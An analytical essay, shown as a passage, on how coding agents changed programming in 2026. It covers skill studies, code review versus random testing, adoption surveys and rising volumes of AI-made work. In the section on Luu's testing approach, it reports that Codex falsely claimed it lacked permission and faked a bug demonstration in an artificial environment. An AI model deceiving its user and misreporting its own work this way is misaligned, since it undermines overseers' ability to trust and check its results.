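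The students then had to extend their websites without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. Agent users started with better code, which made up for their weaker understanding of it. They also understood more when the agent had written simpler code, so bloat makes supervision harder and slower.

A much larger study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. It had to infer AI use from how people practised. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement, but not among those who had reached the major international contests. Those contests forbid AI, so they may select people who practise with AI without letting it do the work for them. The study can't establish whether AI use caused the slower improvement.

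Research outside programming suggests that AI's effect on a person's skill depends on who does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided them, and they improved greatly. The coding equivalent would be for the person to write some of the code and the agent to review it.

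The evidence that experienced programmers are losing skills is still only testimony. Schwartz, in *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, describes "atrophying skills, and understanding less while shipping more" since the start of 2026. A proper test would ask experienced programmers to find hidden bugs in unfamiliar code, repeat this a year later with different code, and compare those who had stopped writing code with those who hadn't. If Karpathy is right, both groups should still find the bugs about equally well.

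### The case for reading

Some programmers argue that people can't understand software unless they work closely with its code. In *Build to Last*, Howard (2025), who has taught programming for decades, worries that developers are "abandoning the very practices that lead to understanding". The same worry underlies Ewerlöf's argument about responsibility and Osmani's about comprehension debt.

ezyang (2026) has a practical way of avoiding this. Anyone who wants to understand every line should treat the AI as "a really fast typist" and make it write the code exactly as they would have. Reading is then easy, because the code already follows the person's own plan. This is close to what Karpathy liked about autocomplete in October, and it gives up much of the time an agent could save by working alone.

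Finding bugs is also only one of the four purposes Beck lists for code review. The others are spreading knowledge through the team, sharing ownership of the code and keeping its style consistent. Automated tests do little to spread knowledge or share ownership. But Beck points out that all four purposes depend on people working slowly enough for review to be feasible, and agents have made review much harder.

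In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph thinks reviewers should be more suspicious of a model than of a colleague, because a model can write sophisticated code and still make very common mistakes. It also won't learn from a correction, so Glyph wants reviewers to add an automatic check whenever they notice an error, which means careful review also leads to more testing.

### Luu's case for testing

Luu goes much further and is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed. That may seem odd after what happened when Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Luu, in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, an essay from July 2026, tells the rest of the story:

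1. Codex blamed a change from outside the dates it had been given, then one or two others that were obviously wrong.
2. It settled on a plausible change and said it had confirmed this with a test.
3. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it didn't have permission, and offered to record one in an automated browser instead.
4. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it.
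5. Luu felt that something was off and tried both versions by hand. The bug did not appear as the video showed. Codex had built an artificial environment to fake it.

Luu responded by using agents more, but with better checks modeled on those at Centaur, a small processor company where Luu worked until 2013. About 20 designers and 20 test engineers kept roughly a thousand machines running tests at all times. About 80% of the machines generated new random tests, and the rest repeated old ones. Nobody reviewed code by default, and people wrote almost no tests by hand, yet Centaur shipped fewer than one serious user-visible bug a year. Luu recalls that when a group once read all of the code as an experiment, they found only a handful of bugs.

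A little arithmetic shows why new tests are better than repeated ones. If a fraction p of possible inputs triggers a fault, then:

chance that N random tests find the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A thousand random tests have about a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in 10,000, and 100,000 are almost certain to find it. Running the same thousand tests a hundred times leaves the chance at about 10%. But if the generator never produces an input that triggers the fault, no number of tests will find it.

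Agents are bad at that part. Luu finds they can write a random tester that exposes real bugs within minutes, but the tester misses basic cases a person would include even in a hurry. So Luu tells them how to vary and combine the inputs. Other agents, some told to be contrarian, then check whether each reported bug is real. Luu still asks for videos, but has one agent examine the video while another examines the code that produced it.

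Running the code catches more mistakes than discussing it. When Luu asked agents to explain when a bug had appeared, they were wrong about half the time, even after several rounds of independent analysis. Most of the wrong explanations disappeared when the agents had to test them by running the program. Such tests work only if the agents run the real program, as the faked video shows.

Luu also built a system at work that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests and adds tests for the bugs it finds. It has produced no known false alarms, but people there still review every fix. If Luu leaves these systems alone for a few days or a week, they still do some useful work, but much less than with daily attention.

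Centaur is an impressive example, but its designers had written the code themselves and presumably understood it. A team that lets agents write all its code and stops reading it has no such people to ask. Centaur also spent about 55% of its effort on testing, and some of its test engineers had decades of practice. Luu says the method has worked for every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit, and others who tried it found bugs immediately. These results are good evidence for adding random tests, but they support dropping review less strongly.

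### What each method misses

Suppose a restaurant's app splits a bill with the line `share = round(total / people, 2)`. If three people split 10 euros, each pays 3.33, which leaves the bill a cent short. A reviewer could easily miss this. A test that tries random bills and group sizes, and checks that the shares add up to the bill, would catch it within a few tries.

Now suppose the app also writes every customer's card number to an unprotected file. The shares still add up, so that test passes, but someone reading the code would probably notice the problem. In the thread that bigwheels started, the user chrisjj similarly worried about leaked secrets and hidden malware, because a program can contain them and still produce the right output. Automatic security checks find some of these problems, but only those that somebody thought to look for.

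Testing code and reading it can both miss a wrong assumption. If the restaurant wanted each person to pay for what they ordered, code that split the bill equally would pass the test and look fine to a reviewer who didn't know that.

A person can sometimes judge results without being able to write the code or even follow it. Luu knew nothing about game-playing AI but directed agents to build a program that plays the board game Azul, largely by plotting data and noticing what looked wrong. The reigning world champion said it "def seems stronger than me". Luu still needed judgement to choose the right measure, because such a program can learn to beat all its earlier versions without getting better against people.

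Willison wrote in August that the skill that matters is instructing agents confidently and then verifying the result, which sometimes means reading every line. But he thinks "eyeballing every line" was never the most effective check. Playing a home-made game may be enough to check it, but for payment code it makes sense to have both random tests and a careful reader.

### Coders and builders

Karpathy expects agents to divide coders from builders. Les Orchard describes a similar split in *Grief and the AI Split*, which Willison (2026) quoted in March. Orchard thinks "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people" always existed, but nobody could tell them apart while both had to write code by hand, and now they can make different choices.

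In the bigwheels thread, chrisjj asked Willison whether he had verified each line of his plug-in, and the user mlrtime replied, "I don't care about the lines, I care about the output!" Crnjanski saw reactions to Karpathy's post split between people who enjoyed directing agents and people who felt they were no longer really programming.

Dash (2026) divides programmers differently, into people who took up coding as a stable job and people who have coded since childhood and still do it at weekends. He expects both groups to have a hard time. The first group may lose their jobs even if they are happy to use agents and enjoy the result.

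The evidence for Karpathy's forecast is mostly people describing themselves, and many of them don't fit either camp. Schwartz reports feeling both awe and grief. One reader in the bigwheels thread enjoyed assembling a Lego set and then liked the result too much to take it apart. In Anthropic's trial, both groups reported enjoying the tasks, though some people in the AI group wrote that they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. Nobody seems to have asked programmers what they liked about the job before they tried agents and then checked who kept using them.

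## Did the change spread, and did the flood of poor work arrive?

In his notes, Karpathy guessed that the same change was happening to "well into double digit percent of engineers", while awareness of it among the general public was in the "low single digit percent", as erdscribe quotes him. He also forecast that 2026 would bring a "slopacolypse", a flood of nearly right work.

Karpathy was right that many programmers were taking up coding agents, but he may have been slightly early about how many had agents write most of their code. The flood of new code also arrived. Some of it was nearly right in the way he meant, but nobody has measured how much.

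### Who had changed by January?

Using AI was already normal by the time Karpathy wrote. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But those figures include people who only ask a chatbot about error messages.

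JetBrains, which makes IDEs, surveyed developers in January 2026. According to gu-log's *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), it reached more than 10,000 of them through advertisements that didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts. JetBrains (2026) found that 90% regularly used at least one AI tool at work, and gu-log adds that 74% used one built for developers. Neither figure is much evidence for or against Karpathy's claim, because he would have counted in both in October 2025, when he was using autocomplete and writing most of the code himself.

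In January, 18% of professional developers used Claude Code at work and 3% used Codex, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Some people used both, so between 18% and 21% used at least one. Others used agents inside other products, such as Cursor.

Karpathy claimed a bigger change than that. If half of the people using Claude Code or Codex had handed over most of their coding, they would have made up about 10% of developers. For the share to be "well into" double digits, either most Claude Code and Codex users had done so or many Cursor users had too. That is possible, but the survey doesn't show whether it happened.

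The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) came closer to asking the right question. It surveyed more than 900 of the newsletter's subscribers in January and February. corsummit reports that 75% of them used AI for at least half of their work, and 56% did at least 70% of their engineering work "with AI assistance". The second figure is weak evidence that Karpathy was far too cautious, because an engineer who types every line with autocomplete switched on could truthfully answer 100%, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI tools are probably keener on them than most.

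In *State of Agentic Coders*, Burk (2026) sorted respondents by how they worked in the first quarter of the year. The largest group, at 31%, wrote prompts, reviewed the resulting code and made targeted fixes, almost exactly as Karpathy described in his notes. Most respondents weren't coordinating several agents. However, 52% of respondents used Claude Code, nearly three times the share in the JetBrains survey, so this was an unusually enthusiastic group.

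Shawabawa3, a user in the thread that bigwheels started, had made the same change without noticing when it happened. They began by copying more and more code into ChatGPT, moved on to prompts inside an IDE and then to agents, and eventually realised "I barely hand code anymore". Database designs and queries were an exception, because a tiny mistake in them can do a lot of damage.

### What changed by the autumn

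JetBrains asked again between May and July, this time surveying more than 15,000 professional developers:

| Share of professional developers | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use Claude Code at work | 18% | 39% |
| Use Codex at work | 3% | 16% |
| Use Cursor at work | 18% | 12% |
| Have heard of Codex | 27% | 65% |

By then, 90% used a coding agent at work at least once a week and 68% used one every day. The 90% figure from January was for AI tools of any kind, so the matching figures don't show that nothing had changed.

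JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so it benefits if agents seem indispensable. But the product that grew most belongs to another company, and JetBrains weighted its results by region, employment and familiarity with its own products. The January figures come from a different series of surveys, so small differences are unreliable, but the change of survey is unlikely to explain why Claude Code's share doubled.

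The only figure from late 2026 for the share of code written by AI is 47%, which Cross (2026) reports from the same JetBrains survey in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. If this is an average over developers, it doesn't show how many of them reached Karpathy's 80%. The share who did could be anywhere from zero, if AI wrote 47% of every developer's code, to 59% (47 / 80), if AI wrote 80% of some developers' code and none of everyone else's.

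Public code gives a lower figure. Amplifying (2026) examined the 600 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in August and found a visible sign of an agent in 21% of them, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The true share is probably higher because agents' work isn't always labeled. The figure also counts pull requests rather than people, so one busy user of agents can count many times.

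By April, AI was writing most of the pull requests at the 802-developer company that He and colleagues studied, so the change had clearly reached ordinary developers at work. But the company had ordered its developers to double their output with AI.

### Daily use, limited trust

Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its latest survey. It asked how far people trusted what AI tools and agents produce, and 14,304 of them answered:

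| Answer | Share |
|---|---:|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

The site counts everyone except the doubters and reports that 87% have some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. This overstates the change in opinion, because the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. The most common answer is close to Karpathy's position in January, when he delegated most of his code and checked the parts he cared about.

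Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Developers who work with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on. The preference for familiar code suggests that the second kind of expansion Karpathy described, working on code he previously didn't know enough to work on, is less typical than the first.

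More use of AI hasn't brought everyone larger time savings. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, found that the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering managers reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Perhaps the people who gained most had adopted AI first, and later users brought the share down. Developers may also have stopped counting time they no longer expect to spend. Either way, the number of users is a poor measure of how much they gain.

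### What AI companies report about themselves

Cherny's 100% was an early report from a company insider of a complete switch to agent-written code, and others have followed. In November, OpenAI's Brian Yang told a conference that Codex agents had built the company's advertising product for ChatGPT with no human-written code. The talk's title described it as a $100 million product built in six weeks. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) adds that Yang listed code "slop" and unsafe actions by agents among the risks, and advised other companies to adopt agents gradually. OpenAI sells Codex, so the claim deserves some caution, though advertisements don't normally include such warnings.

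Jacob Sansbury, who runs an online game called Spawn, says that agents develop it by themselves and release changes every hour, and that the company spends 30 times as much on tokens as on salaries (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison has trouble imagining this approach for software where mistakes matter more.

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. A spokesperson had said in January that AI wrote 70% to 90% of Anthropic's code. So AI could write most of a company's code while people still led nearly all of the work. The measure isn't independent, since Claude supplied some of the ratings.

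### 79% for one job, 25% for another

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its own researchers use coding agents. It estimates how often the agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | Period in 2026 | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---:|
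| Would take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run tracks its measurements and flags anything that looks wrong. Inference and serving code runs the finished model for users. It has to be fast, handle many requests at once and fit into a large existing system, so code that gives the right answers can still be unacceptable. That probably explains much of the gap, although the tasks may also have differed in length.

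*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) claims in its headline that agents "stumble on core software engineering" and in its summary that they fail 75% of the inference coding tasks. This overstates the failures, because the 75% includes jobs on which an agent did most of the work and a person stepped in. Karpathy's "edits and touchups" were interventions of that kind, so agents could have written 80% of his code even if few of his tasks counted as successes by OpenAI's standard.

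OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose agents finish 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn which tasks suit agents and the routine share rises to 72%, the success rate rises to 46%. This would reproduce the whole rise from March to October. The models did improve during those months, so better task choices probably explain only part of the rise. Researchers may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents got better, which would hide some of the improvement.

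In interviews, the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that many respondents found the agents useful.

### Why Karpathy was an unusually good customer

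Karpathy is an expert, so he could tell an agent which server software to install and recognise that MenuGen should not match payments by email address. Willison wrote in September that agents "make software engineering even harder", because getting the most from them takes so much discipline and knowledge. A beginner can have an agent write as large a share of the code, but is less likely to notice when the result is wrong.

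He was also working alone, so no colleague had to review his changes or explain unwritten rules to his agent. In Stack Overflow's survey, about 10% of respondents work in an organisation of one, up from 4% the year before. Stack Overflow's chief executive thinks agents are helping people set up on their own, though layoffs could also explain the increase. Most of the other respondents have to fit their agents into a team.

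His projects that winter were also mostly new. Within days, *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* suggested that this mattered, and the study of 802 developers later found a much larger gain in recent codebases than in old ones. Osmani, who wrote *The 80% Problem* and was one of the more careful critics of the January notes, has since moved closer to Cherny's Claude Code team. By October he was co-writing an account of how the team reviews code.

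Karpathy also works almost entirely with text, which not all programmers do. Game developers in the thread bigwheels started pointed out that much of a game's logic may be in visual scripts, which are diagrams that AI tools couldn't read in January. One of them had the impression that game developers were more averse to AI than other programmers, although an agent's quick prototypes ought to suit them.

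### Had the public noticed?

Karpathy's impression was that a low single-digit percentage of the public was aware of the change, and whether that is right depends on what counts as awareness. Collins had already made "vibe coding" its word of the year, so the idea of programming by talking to a computer was already public. Far fewer people could have known that professional programmers had begun in the previous few weeks to hand most of their work to coding agents. Only 27% of developers had heard of Codex in January, so his figure is plausible for awareness of this recent shift among the whole population.

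Public awareness of the change probably didn't stay that low for long. Paul Ford described it to readers of the *New York Times* within weeks. To test the claim properly, a pollster would have needed to ask a random sample of adults in January whether they thought programmers still wrote most of their own code. Asking whether they had heard of ChatGPT would have produced a much higher number but little evidence of whether they knew about this change.

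### More of everything on GitHub

Karpathy expected the "slopacolypse", a flood of poor work, to reach GitHub, Substack, arXiv, X, Instagram and digital media in general. The Decoder quotes him describing the work as "almost right, but not quite". His forecast is about the quality of the work, but most of the available numbers measure its quantity.

Willison reports figures that GitHub presented in October 2026. Users were merging 220 million pull requests a month, triple the number less than a year earlier. Commits had more than tripled to 7.38 billion a month, with most of the growth since the summer, and the number of new repositories (project folders) had doubled to 30.3 million.

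A merged pull request has passed someone's inspection, but on a personal project the inspector may be the author. Some of the growth may also come from programmers changing how they submit their work. Willison now makes most of his changes through pull requests that an agent opens for him. A programmer who used to save changes directly and now submits the same changes as pull requests would raise the count without producing more.

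Even if average quality stayed the same, the increase in volume could cause trouble. If one in ten merged pull requests is poor, a rise in the monthly total from 73 million to 220 million increases the number of poor ones from about 7 million to 22 million. The number of experienced people available to find and repair them has not tripled.

### The copies of curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that a vast amount of other software relies on. Poor AI-generated work was already a problem for him before Karpathy's forecast. In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying for reports of security flaws, after a year in which fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw and AI generated many of the bad ones.

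In November, Stenberg wrote about a newer problem. People had used agents to rewrite curl's 185,000 lines of C as 340,000 lines of Rust. This took just over three weeks, during which the real project fixed just over 200 bugs. Willison quotes him as saying that none of the rewrites had those fixes. Stenberg expected another 200 fixes within a month and asked whether the clones would keep up.

Even if each copy passed every test that existed when its agents began, it would be out of date by the time they finished. That makes the copies a good example of work that is almost right. Stenberg naturally prefers his own version, and an agent could presumably copy the fixes too. But somebody would have to keep asking it to for years, and a person who rewrites curl to see if an agent can do it may not want to do that.

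### Papers and proofs

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, had also begun to defend itself before the forecast. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and blamed AI for making them so quick to write. The rule doesn't cover papers with new results.

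A rise in the number of such papers doesn't necessarily mean that they are getting worse. Suppose a conference usually receives 1,000 papers, of which 250 deserve a place, and then submissions double. If all the additional papers are poor, 250 of the 2,000 deserve a place, or 12.5%, but if they are as good as the earlier ones, 500 do. AI models also proved a great many theorems in 2026, which is a good reason to expect more real results.

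Some of the new work did contain mistakes. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and made more corrections later in the month, according to The Rundown AI. The company corrected the errors quickly and in public, as mathematicians have long done. It had also published many of the proofs in a form that lets a computer check them for errors of this kind.

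### A typo and twelve hours of work

Careful people can also produce poor or unwanted work. In October, Willison wanted an add-on that would let SQLite, a small database program, answer questions in a query language called SPARQL. He typed the request on his phone, and the word "delete" accidentally ended up in the middle of it. Claude Code worked on the request for more than 12 hours.

Willison seems to have received a complete implementation, but he found that "it's not remotely feasible to review the code", and even reading the documentation would take serious effort. He wondered how valuable the program could be if he had created it on a whim and wouldn't take the time to understand what it could do.
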